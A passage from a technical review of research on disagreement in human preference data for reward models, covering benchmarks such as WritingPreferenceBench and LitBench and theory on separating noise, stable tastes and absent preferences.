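| Trained on every annotator's choice, MultiPref | 67% | 58% |
| Trained on the majority choice, HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% |
| Trained on every annotator's choice, HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% |

All the models were too confident about ties. Training on every annotator's choice helped, as one would expect, because a majority label makes a 3–1 split look unanimous.

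The team concludes that reward models are about as decisive on diverging pairs, where annotators disagree, as on pairs where they agree. Results from one model, which the team trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, partly support this. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 0.86 on ties and 1.22 on diverging pairs, halfway between the other two. The gap was wider, at 1.34, on pairs where annotators held strong and opposite preferences.

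A narrow gap is therefore a poor sign of disagreement. When one pair was strongly contested and the other was agreed, picking the pair with the narrower gap identified the contested one 40 to 49 percent of the time across the ordinary reward models, slightly worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Distributional models did better, though the original training method performed poorly on this data. Models trained this way identified the contested pair 55 percent of the time on MultiPref and 57 percent on HelpSteer2, but their pairwise accuracy was only 53 and 57 percent. Zhang and colleagues changed the training to also use ties and the strength of each preference. Their version identified the contested pair 62 and 58 percent of the time, and its pairwise accuracy was 66.4 and 68.4 percent, compared with 66.3 and 68.3 percent for the best ordinary models.

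Disagreement is thus partly predictable from the text, so it cannot come only from slips that are equally likely on every pair. It could still come from slips that are more common on long or difficult responses.

### Whether people differ in stable ways

If preferences depend on who the annotator is, a person's past choices should help predict their next one. Past choices would not help if annotators were making random mistakes or picking at random because they had no preference. Most preference datasets contain too few choices per person to test this.

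*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) begins with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced. They scored secular choices as 1, balanced ones as 0.5 and traditional ones as 0, then averaged each person's scores. They did the same for the contrast between self-expression and security. Most people were near the middle on both scales, but every country had a substantial number towards each extreme.

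This spread is weaker evidence of stable differences than the size of the survey suggests, because each average is based on only about seven choices. If everyone picked at random among the three selected responses, a quarter of people would still average below 0.3 or above 0.7.

The team then built Community Alignment, a dataset better suited to the question. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations, and 2,582 of the prompts have at least ten annotators. To make the responses differ in substance, the team had a language model write several at once, with instructions to represent diverse values. When models answer in their usual way, they seldom produce, for example, both a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving, so annotators seldom get to show which they prefer.

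Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used this dataset to test whether differences between annotators persist from one choice to the next. They identified features on which responses differ, such as whether an answer recommends practical steps or a change of mindset, then used a few of each annotator's choices to estimate how much that person cared about certain subjective features. These estimates improved predictions of the same person's other choices. At least some disagreement therefore comes from lasting differences between people, though how much accuracy such information can add is a separate question.

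Preferences also vary with the setting. Movva and colleagues compared several datasets, controlling for length and leaving out prompts with objectively correct answers. Giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised a response's chance of being preferred by 8 percentage points on Reddit, but asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points in the PRISM conversations. Refusing a request lowered the chance by 31 points on LMArena, whereas Anthropic's annotators tended to prefer responses that deflected violent or illegal requests.

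Developers often combine such datasets, which gives a reward model opposite labels for similar behaviour. However, the setting is hidden only if the model can't infer it. Reddit questions seldom read like attempts to provoke a chatbot, so the prompt may be enough to show which preferences apply, as it was in Anthropic's original data.

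## The view that the reward model misses what the text contains

On this view, annotators have real preferences, record them correctly and base them on the text of the responses. The reward model receives the same text but weights the wrong features. For example, an annotator may choose a story for its surprising ending, while the reward model scores the other story higher because it is longer and tidier.

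The decisive evidence for this view would be a second model that scores far higher on the same pairs, given only the same text. If the second model is right 80 percent of the time, the accuracy ceiling must be at least about 80 percent. If the first model scores 55 percent, at least about 25 points of its errors are avoidable. Noisy labels, absent preferences and missing context can together explain at most about 20 points.

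Chatbot Arena votes are one such case, since Liu and colleagues' newer reward model beat their previous one of the same size by about 15 points. But for many Chatbot Arena prompts, one answer is objectively better. Creative writing is a harder test, because people can prefer one of two responses even when neither contains a mistake.

### The gap on WritingPreferenceBench

Ying, Li and colleagues introduced WritingPreferenceBench in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) and revised it in January 2026. The benchmark, which they built in three steps, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in genres from poetry to advertising copy.

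1. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15 percent of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual errors or ignoring the prompt.
2. Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, took an eight-hour training course. They then scored responses from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative enough to publish).
3. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and there was no obvious confounder such as a large difference in length.

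The team compared scalar reward models, which score each response separately, with generative ones. A generative reward model usually reads both responses together, writes a comparison and then picks the better one, but its choice may depend on which response comes first.

Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7 percent accuracy, and fourteen general language models prompted as judges averaged 53.9 percent. The best generative reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8 percent on the English pairs. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors, and that predicting taste may require written reasoning. If the 81.8 percent is sound, the labels are highly predictable from the text, and the scalar models score nearly 30 points below what the text allows.

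| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

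The full results are much less clear-cut. The 81.8 percent is one model's score in one language. The six generative scores average about 65 percent, or 58 percent without RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The best scalar model does as well in English as the larger DeepSeek-based generative model. A score of 62.6 percent on 1,200 pairs is also far above what guessing would produce.

Writing out reasoning didn't reliably help the general language models either. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1 percent in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored highest of the 14, at 68.7 percent.

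### A score that did not hold up

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report that the winning model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scores 59.8 percent on the English pairs, 22 points lower than before. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B scores 57.4 percent, within a point of the original. They don't comment on the discrepancy. With 59.8 in place of 81.8, the three generative models average about 60 percent in English and the four scalar models 52 percent, so a gap of nearly 30 points shrinks to seven.

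The order of the responses may explain part of the difference. On a test of instruction following, Xu and colleagues found that another generative model, RRM-7B, scored 29.6 percent with the responses in one order and 75.8 percent with the order reversed. If Ying's team always put the chosen response in the same position, a model that favoured that position would score well without judging the writing. However, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score changed by at most 12 points in the same set of order tests, so order probably doesn't account for the full 22-point difference.

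The scalar results also probably contain a row copied from another by mistake. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and the much larger Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models would hardly ever match so closely.

Ying and colleagues also emphasize how widely each model's accuracy varies between genres. In Chinese poetry, for instance, AceMath-7B scored 18.2 percent and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 81.8 percent. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only 11 pairs. If so, AceMath-7B got two pairs right and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B got nine, and differences that large can easily arise by chance.

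### How good the labels are

The selection rule is weaker than it sounds, since two of three annotators would always agree even if all three chose by coin toss. The chosen English responses scored 2.9 on average and the rejected ones 1.6. Because the team selected pairs with a gap in scores, from up to 100 responses per prompt, some gaps may be due to luck or one annotator's taste rather than a difference in quality.

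The responses also differ in length, although the paper describes them as matched. In English, the chosen responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Their medians are closer, at 962 and 792, because a minority of the chosen responses are extremely long. The spread of lengths is three times as wide among the chosen responses. A model could therefore gain some accuracy from length alone, so a high score on this benchmark wouldn't necessarily show that it can judge style.

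One of the low scores is good evidence that the labels are predictable. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B share the same English row, which includes a score of 33.9 percent on fiction. Fiction covers 15 of the benchmark's 51 categories and roughly 300 English pairs, and guessing would almost never score that low over so many pairs. Reversing every choice would have given 66 percent, so the text contains information about these labels, and whichever model produced the row used it in the wrong direction.

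The annotators' scoring guide suggests how this could happen. It penalises rigid templates, such as a subheading on every paragraph. A reward model that had learned to favour neatly organised chat answers would tend to choose the wrong story. The guide is also hidden context, because the annotators had it and the reward models did not.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer language models as judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Accuracy ranged from 51 to 64 percent, with a mean of 57.8. Adding explicit criteria to the instructions changed mean accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a lack of explicit criteria doesn't seem to be the main problem for these judges.

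Swapping the order of the two responses changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 79 percent of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's on 62 percent and Kimi-K2.6's on 11 percent. Bad labels can't cause these reversals, because the judge isn't shown the labels. The judge either missed a difference that the annotators reported or gave the order more weight than the writing.

The reversals can also obscure how accurate a judge is on other pairs. A judge that contradicts itself on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly half on that pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.4 percent overall, so it must have agreed with the annotators on about 72 percent of the 100 or so pairs where its verdict was stable. Those pairs may have been easier. But stable verdicts were not always accurate, since the same calculation gives Kimi-K2.6 only 57 percent on its stable pairs.

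### Reward models trained on stories

None of these results shows how well a model could do if it were trained on the same kind of writing and labels it is tested on. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. It treats the story with more upvotes in each pair as the better one. To make upvotes a fairer measure of quality, the team required at least 10 per story and a clear difference within each pair. The more popular story also had to be the later one, so that extra time on the site couldn't explain its lead. Finally, the team removed pairs until the more popular story was longer as often as it was shorter.

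The training set has 43,827 pairs and the test set 2,480. The best scalar model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reached 78 percent. Among judges without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73 percent, while a Llama model of the same size as the scalar model scored 58 percent. Both Llama models were tested on the same text and labels, so at least 20 points of the weaker one's errors were avoidable.

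This supports the view much more strongly than the WritingPreferenceBench result does, and it doesn't depend on generative models. Fein and colleagues also trained a model that reads both stories and answers only "A" or "B", and it did about as well as the scalar one. When they trained a model to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72 percent. They suggest that the reasoning adds noise when the task is to judge a story. Another possible cause is that the model learned GPT-4.1's mistakes, since GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning used for training and scored only 70 percent as a judge itself.

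Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, used a different kind of generative model on the same benchmark. The model first lists criteria suited to the prompt, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, and then picks the better story. They trained it mostly on LitBench pairs, swapping the order of the stories half the time so that it wouldn't learn to favour one position.

| Model | LitBench accuracy before training | After training |
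|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.3% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 80.7% |

Wei and colleagues describe these figures as agreement with AI judges, but their scores for six well-known models exactly match those that Fein and colleagues measured against upvotes, so the labels are probably the upvotes. The best result is less than three points above the scalar model's 78 percent and comes from a different base model. Written criteria may help a little, but far less than training on similar stories did.

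LitBench's labels are easier to predict than one person's choice, because upvotes pool the opinions of many readers. A score of 78 percent therefore shows that much of a community's shared taste can be predicted from the text, but a reward model might not predict individual annotators as well.

### Transfer to unfamiliar kinds of text

The scalar models tested on WritingPreferenceBench were trained on other kinds of preference data, in one case on mathematics. Their scores therefore depend both on whether the labels are predictable and on whether what the models learned elsewhere applies to creative writing.

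*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public reward models on several benchmarks. Good performance on RewardBench 2, where the right answers are mostly set in advance, did not predict good performance on stories.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| UniRRM-14B | 72.7% | 63.1% |
| CE-RM-4B | 70.8% | 57.4% |
| GRAM-Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 62.2% |
| RM-R1-14B | 65.3% | 65.1% |
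| UltraRM-13B | 53.1% | 69.8% |
| GRAM-R²-3B | 50.9% | 62.6% |

UltraRM-13B, an older scalar model, did best on LitBench despite being second to last on RewardBench 2. It beat the generative RM-R1-14B by nearly five points.

A small amount of relevant training data isn't enough either. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 60,000 pairs, only some of them LitBench stories, and its LitBench accuracy rose from 62.8 to at most 65.7 percent. Wei and colleagues trained a model of the same size and family mostly on LitBench, and it reached 79.6 percent. The training methods also differed, so the data mix may not explain the whole gap.

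The same experiments show that models can learn more from a pair if they are told why people preferred one response. Li and colleagues had critiques from human annotators for 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. They rewarded the model for covering the points that such a critique would make, as well as for picking the preferred response. This raised LitBench accuracy by 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.9 points for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with training on the preference labels alone. The models trained without critiques had missed something that the text contained, since the pairs and labels were identical.

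A model can choose the right response for the wrong reason. On a general preference test set, the Gemma model's critiques largely missed the human annotators' main arguments in 17 percent of the cases where it chose correctly. For a version trained without the reward for good critiques, the figure was 26 percent. This happens easily when there are only two possible answers, and training only on which response won then reinforces the wrong reason.

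Training on Reddit stories also transferred poorly to stories written by AI. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their scalar reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the highest-scoring story 57 percent of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41 percent. That lead is modest, since the two extremes of 64 stories should have been easy to tell apart. The reward model may have scored the unfamiliar stories inaccurately, or the preferences of individual crowd workers may have been harder to predict than pooled upvotes.

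### What a near-chance score says about the labels

A reward model can show that labels are predictable by scoring well on an unfamiliar test, but a low score does not show that they are unpredictable. Qwen3-0.6B scored 47.7 percent on LitBench before training. That result alone could have suggested that the upvotes were random or depended on facts outside the text, but after training, the same small model scored 72.8 percent.

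The scalar models' 52.7 percent on WritingPreferenceBench is therefore no evidence that annotators were careless, had no preference or relied on missing context. The benchmark's highest trustworthy scores are more informative. RM-Mistral-7B, which reads each response separately and so can't be affected by their order, scored 62.6 percent in English. Xu and colleagues' generative model, whose verdicts hardly change with order on other tests, scored 63.2 percent. The best judge that Chen and colleagues tested in both orders scored 63.9 percent on a smaller sample. The accuracy ceiling is probably at least 63 percent. If so, about 10 of the average scalar model's 47 points of error were avoidable, and the other 37 could be due to any of the four explanations.

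Low accuracy is better evidence about the labels when a model has already trained on many similar pairs. On LitBench, increasing model size from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters raised accuracy after training by 4.8 points, while going from 4 to 8 billion added only 1.1. This may mean that accuracy is approaching its ceiling, although larger models or better training data could still raise it.

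## Which data could tell the explanations apart

Once a reward model has learned all it can from the text, its remaining errors look the same whether annotators slipped, had no preference or wanted different things. For example, an 83–17 split could come from random slips or from a minority with different tastes. Showing the same annotators the pair again would separate these two cases. Annotators who slip at random would contradict their own earlier choice 28 percent of the time, as often as they contradict each other, while those with settled tastes would never contradict themselves.

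In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota work out in general which kinds of data can separate which causes.

### Three quantities behind a split

Imagine showing one pair to the same annotator many times, with no memory of earlier answers. Each time, the annotator strictly prefers response A, strictly prefers response B, or has no strict preference. Call the share of times the annotator prefers A, minus the share of times the annotator prefers B, the annotator's lean. It is 1 for someone who always prefers A, −1 for someone who always prefers B, and 0 for someone who favours neither overall. Three numbers then describe the whole population:

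- The average preference, μ, is the average lean.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the leans across annotators. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean, and 1 if half the annotators always prefer A and the other half always prefer B.
- The no-preference share, α, is how often annotators have no strict preference, averaged over all of them.

Most preference datasets contain anonymous forced choices, which means that annotators must pick a winner and nobody links the choices that came from the same person. The theory assumes that an annotator without a preference tosses a fair coin. The chance that a randomly drawn annotator chooses A is then

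P(A chosen) = (1 + μ) / 2

A 70–30 split therefore means that μ is 0.4. Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so collecting more choices of this kind can't reveal them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ and α can take any values from zero upwards that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limits exist because someone who has no preference in a share a of viewings can't have a lean larger than 1 − a. Squaring a lean never increases its size, so the average squared lean, which equals μ² + τ by the definition of variance, is at most 1 − α.

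With a 70–30 split, the no-preference share could be anything from 0 to 60 percent. Even if it is 30 percent, the split doesn't determine persistent disagreement. If every annotator has a 55 percent chance of preferring A, a 15 percent chance of preferring B and a 30 percent chance of having no preference, persistent disagreement is zero. If instead 55 percent of annotators always prefer A, 15 percent always prefer B and 30 percent never have a preference, it is 0.54, the most that the formula allows.

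A 50–50 split allows the most extreme possibilities:

| What lies behind the 50–50 split | τ | α | How often annotators contradict their own earlier choice | How often they would declare a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's strict preference changes at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

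A developer might want to clean the labels in the first population, personalise the model in the second and stop forcing choices in the third. But a rule for picking among these actions can't adapt to the population if it uses only anonymous forced choices, because the data look the same in all three. If two of the populations need different actions, the rule will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however many choices the developer collects.

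Assuming that annotators with no preference choose at random can make forced choices look more informative than they are. Suppose annotators have no preference in half of the comparisons, and in those they pick the longer response 80 percent of the time. The longer response would get 65 percent of the votes even if strict preferences were evenly divided. Unless we know how people choose when they have no preference, we can't reliably infer even the average preference from anonymous forced choices.

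### Repeated pairs and a tie option

Researchers could measure the missing values of τ and α by showing some pairs to the same annotator twice, which would give τ, and by letting annotators decline to pick a winner, which would give α.

An annotator with lean L chooses A with probability (1 + L)/2 and B with probability (1 − L)/2. The chance that two choices by this annotator differ is twice the product of those probabilities, or (1 − L²)/2. Averaging over annotators gives

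disagreement with oneself = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

Two different annotators disagree at the rate

disagreement across people = (1 − μ²) / 2

Subtracting one from the other and doubling the result gives

τ = 2 × (disagreement across people − disagreement with oneself)

If people differ in lasting ways, they agree with themselves more than with each other. If they don't, the two rates are equal.

The same equation holds for averages over a dataset, so a developer can estimate average persistent disagreement without many labels on every pair. With 1,000 pairs, each judged by two people and then judged again by one of them, the standard error of τ would be roughly 0.04. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. In one small exception, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the same response after three days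 in 68 percent of comparisons.

If people can declare a tie, the share of responses that are ties measures α directly, and the difference between the shares of votes for A and for B is the average preference. Repeating questions can't measure α, because people contradict themselves just as often when their preferences change at random as when they have none. Repeats are still needed to tell a divided population from one whose strict preferences change at random, because nobody declares a tie in either.

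### An example with 40 and 25 percent disagreement

Suppose two annotators disagree on a pair 40 percent of the time, and one annotator who sees the pair twice reverses the first choice 25 percent of the time. Persistent disagreement is then 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30. Lasting differences between annotators account for 15 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, and the other 25 would remain even if the same person made both choices.

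The disagreement across people also shows that μ² is 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.20, which corresponds to a split of about 72–28. The average squared lean is therefore 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. Since α can't exceed 1 minus the average squared lean, the no-preference share could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Very different populations fit these figures:

| | Everyone has a preference | Half have no preference |
|---|---|---|
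| Annotators who favour A | 82%, who choose it 85% of the time | 47%, who always choose it |
| Annotators who favour B | 18%, who choose it 85% of the time | 3%, who always choose it |
| Annotators who toss a coin | None | 50% |
| Disagreement across people | 40% | 40% |
| Disagreement with oneself | 25% | 25% |
| Highest accuracy without knowing who is choosing | 72% | 72% |
| Highest accuracy when each annotator's usual choice is known | 85% | 75% |

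The last row shows that a model given each annotator's taste could gain 13 points of accuracy in the first population but only 3 in the second. A tie option would tell these populations apart, because annotators would never use it in the first and would use it half the time in the second.

The example also gives a general way to estimate how much knowing the annotator could add. Agreement between annotators limits the accuracy of a model that doesn't know who is choosing. Self-agreement, which is how often an annotator repeats an earlier choice, limits the accuracy of a model that does know, by the same algebra. If self-agreement is S, that model's highest possible accuracy is between S and (1 + √(2S − 1))/2. With self-agreement of 75 percent, the range is 75 to 85 percent.

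### How stable tastes and absent preferences can coexist

Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement between annotators to individual preferences, while Ghafouri and colleagues attributed most of the inconsistent ratings they classified to people who had no preference. Both findings can be true because Zhang's team compared different people and Ghafouri's team compared repeated ratings by the same person.

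Suppose 35 percent of annotators always prefer the short necklace answer, 25 percent always prefer the long one, and 40 percent have no preference and toss a coin. Two annotators then disagree 49.5 percent of the time, and an annotator who sees the pair again makes a different choice 20 percent of the time. The difference of 29.5 points, about 60 percent of the disagreement between people, comes from lasting differences in taste. Yet everyone who contradicts an earlier choice belongs to the group without a preference. Researchers could therefore correctly attribute most disagreement between people to stable tastes and all self-contradiction to absent preferences.

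The published percentages also have different denominators. Zhang and colleagues' figure of over 75 percent is a share of disagreements between people, and Ghafouri and colleagues' 57 percent is a share of inconsistent repeats, so they can both be correct even though they add up to more than 100 percent.

The findings are compatible, but one or both may be wrong. Zhang's team inferred individual preferences by reading the responses, and only repeated choices could show that an annotator's preference lasts. Movva and colleagues found that a person's past choices help predict later ones, which makes lasting differences more plausible but doesn't measure how large they are on a given pair. Having the same annotators judge the same pairs more than once, with a tie option, would measure both lasting tastes and absent preferences.

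### The cost of deciding pair by pair

A developer may also want to know which kind of disagreement each pair has. Saravanan and colleagues propose that the developer ask for richer feedback if α is above a chosen threshold, personalise if α is low but τ is above its threshold, and treat the disagreement as noise if both are low.

This requires many more labels than estimating an average. Suppose the true values of τ and α for one pair are each 0.1 away from their thresholds. The paper's formulas guarantee the right action with 95 percent probability if the developer has about 61,000 anonymous choices, 15,000 repeated ones and 960 with a tie option. These guarantees are conservative, so far fewer labels may be enough.

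The team tested the rule on 360 simulated pairs, split equally among the three actions. Each pair had 512 anonymous forced choices, plus 2 to 64 repeated choices and an equal number of choices with a tie option. With only the anonymous choices, the rule did no better than guessing. When only the repeated choices were added, it could identify when to personalise but could not distinguish absent preferences from noise. When only the choices with a tie option were added, it could identify absent preferences but could not distinguish lasting disagreement from noise. With both added, it reliably chose among all three actions.

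All the team's experiments use synthetic data that follow the theory's assumptions. The experiments confirm that the calculations work but don't show whether real annotators behave as the theory assumes. Even the simulated annotation budget is far larger than that of ordinary preference datasets.

### What even this design leaves open

Repeating comparisons and offering a tie option can separate different patterns of disagreement, but these patterns don't always reveal the cause. The table shows how the framework applies to several possible causes.

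| What actually happens | What it looks like in the data |
|---|---|
| Annotators slip at random | Randomness |
| An annotator imagines a different user in each session | Randomness |
| Annotators have lasting differences in taste | Persistent disagreement |
| Some annotators always misread the instructions in the same way | Persistent disagreement |
| Everyone believes the same false claim | A shared preference |
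| Responses seem equally good, or impossible to compare | No preference |

Context that changes between sessions is the most serious problem for the hidden-context explanation. If an annotator pictures a different shopper in each session and changes their answer, the change is counted as random, even though one more sentence in the prompt might have made the answers predictable. A developer who found little persistent disagreement could therefore wrongly conclude that no useful context was missing. To test for this, the developer could specify the user's situation in both sessions and see whether annotators repeat their own answers more often.

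A stable misreading causes the opposite mistake. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" and another "emotionally supportive", and each will answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect this, and suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria. Clearer instructions might be the right response, but a researcher relying on the repeat data would be inclined to personalise the model instead. An error that all annotators make is even harder to detect, because they then agree with each other as well as with themselves.

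The calculation also assumes that the second choice doesn't depend on memory of the first. Suppose all annotators have the same lean and, without memory, would disagree with themselves as often as with each other, 40 percent of the time. If they remember and repeat their earlier answer on three-eighths of the repeats, disagreement with oneself falls to 25 percent. The calculation would then put persistent disagreement at 0.30 when it is zero.

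A long gap between sessions reduces this risk. Reversing the order of the responses also helps, because a habit of choosing the one on the left would otherwise look like a stable preference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both precautions when annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, whereas ratings by different annotators were that close in 78 to 84 percent of comparisons. This doesn't show that preferences are equally stable, because judging similarity is a different task.

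A single tie button also records indifference, incomparability, refusal and having no opinion as the same answer. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would distinguish the first two, if annotators understood the difference and used the buttons honestly. Offering the tie option in both sessions would show whether the same people keep declining to choose, and whether people who often decline tend to lean towards one response when they do choose.

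These measurements test only indirectly whether the reward model misses something in the text. The average preference on each pair determines the accuracy ceiling, and a model that scores well below that ceiling is missing something the text contains.

### Choosing among three responses

Developers sometimes want to know what kinds of people make up a divided population, and comparing more pairs may not reveal this. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the annotators have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. If one group prefers A by a margin of d, the other prefers B by the same margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two groups cancel out:

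P(A chosen) = ½ × 1/(1 + e^−d) + ½ × 1/(1 + e^d) = ½

If two equally large groups of annotators have opposite preferences on every pair, one forced choice from each annotator can't distinguish them from a population in which everybody is indifferent, even with infinitely many annotators.

Asking each annotator to pick a favourite from three responses can reveal the groups. Suppose one group gives rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to a short, a medium and a long answer, and the other group gives the reverse. Under the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing a response is e^reward divided by the sum of that quantity over all three. The overall choices are then:

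| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed groups | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Every pairwise comparison would split 50–50 in both populations, but the low share for the medium answer shows that opinion is divided in one of them. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an econometrics theorem showing that, under certain conditions, such choices can reveal the full distribution of preferences. Each person's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as length or formality. The responses must vary enough in those features, and which responses people see must not depend on their tastes.

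The result also assumes that the randomness in people's choices follows the Bradley-Terry model. If people without a preference avoided the middle option, they could look like two opposed groups. Three-way choices are therefore useful for identifying types of annotator once preferences are known to exist, but they don't replace a tie option.

Having each person judge many varied pairs can provide the same information. However, the number of pairs each person must judge grows with the number of features in the reward, and a realistic reward model could have very many features.

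Chidambaram's team tested choices among three options on simulated users with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made a single choice, and an algorithm sorted users into groups while training a model for each group. For the two opposed personalities, the best model's accuracy was 51.5 and 55.0 percent when users chose between two options, and 58.4 percent for both when they chose among three. Models trained on more data with the true personalities labelled reached 76.0 and 77.3 percent. The third option helped, but one choice per user was far from enough to recover the groups well.

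### What response times add

Developers could also record how long each choice takes, without identifying annotators or asking them anything twice. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah, Huang and Jordan use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. In this model, an annotator gathers noisy evidence over time and chooses the first response if the total reaches b, or the second if it reaches −b. The total changes at an average rate v, which is how much more the annotator values the first response than the second.

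The chance of choosing response A is then 1/(1 + e^−2bv), the Bradley-Terry formula. Choices alone reveal only the product of b and v, so they can't separate a cautious annotator (high b) with a weak preference (low v) from a hasty one with a strong preference. Response times can help, because a large difference in value leads to faster decisions.

The team derived a weight for each response time, so that very quick choices count heavily and very slow ones count little. Averaging the weighted choices, with A counted as positive and B as negative, gives the population's average difference in value. The method also estimates b from the response times, and it works even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice.

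This average differs from Saravanan and colleagues' μ, which measures how often people prefer each response but not how strongly. In the college advice example, the votes favour general advice, but accurate response times could show that grant information is worth more on average.

Response times might also help explain a 50–50 split. In the drift-diffusion model, someone who would choose A 98 percent of the time takes, on average, about half as long to decide as someone with no preference. Quick votes on both sides would therefore suggest a divided population, while slow votes would suggest that most people find the responses about equally good. But an annotator who clicks at random to finish early also votes quickly, so carelessness could look like a strong preference.

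The method was more accurate than using choices alone in simulations and on one real dataset. In that dataset, 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The researchers averaged the preferences they had estimated for each participant, then tried to recover this average from anonymous samples. On a scale where 1 means the recovered preferences point in exactly the same direction as the average, using response times scored about 0.998, a small but consistent improvement over the 0.993 to 0.994 from choices alone.

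This model is harder to apply to comparisons of two long AI responses, because annotators spend much of the time reading and differ in reading speed and caution. The main theory assumes that everyone has the same decision boundary, although the team discusses adjustments for reading time and for different boundaries. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so the method hasn't been tested on them.

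### How little one label can show about itself

Many existing datasets have one label per pair, with no repeats, tie option or response time. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated how well anyone could detect flipped labels in such data. They assume that the true margin d is known and that a label is equally likely to be flipped or intact. The smallest possible error rate is

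minimum error = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The best strategy is to treat a label as correct if it matches the favoured response and as flipped otherwise. This fails whenever the annotator originally chose the less favoured response, and the formula gives the probability of that.

| True margin | Annotators who prefer the favoured response | Minimum error in detecting a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
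| 0.85 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% |

A better algorithm can't beat this limit, because one label doesn't contain enough information. Many everyday pairs probably fall near the top of the table. Margins of 0.19 to 1.43 would reproduce the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness model, and over that range the minimum error falls from 45 to 19 percent.

When flips are rarer, a label that contradicts the favoured response is more likely to be sincere. Suppose a quarter of labels are flipped and the margin is 1. Then about 48 percent of the labels that contradict the favoured response are flipped, so reversing them all would do slightly more harm than good. At a margin of 2, about 71 percent are flipped, and reversing them would help. Wang, Zheng and colleagues called the labels that their reward models contradicted most strongly incorrect, which is safer than calling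 labels near zero margin incorrect. But their models' margins were only estimates of the true ones.

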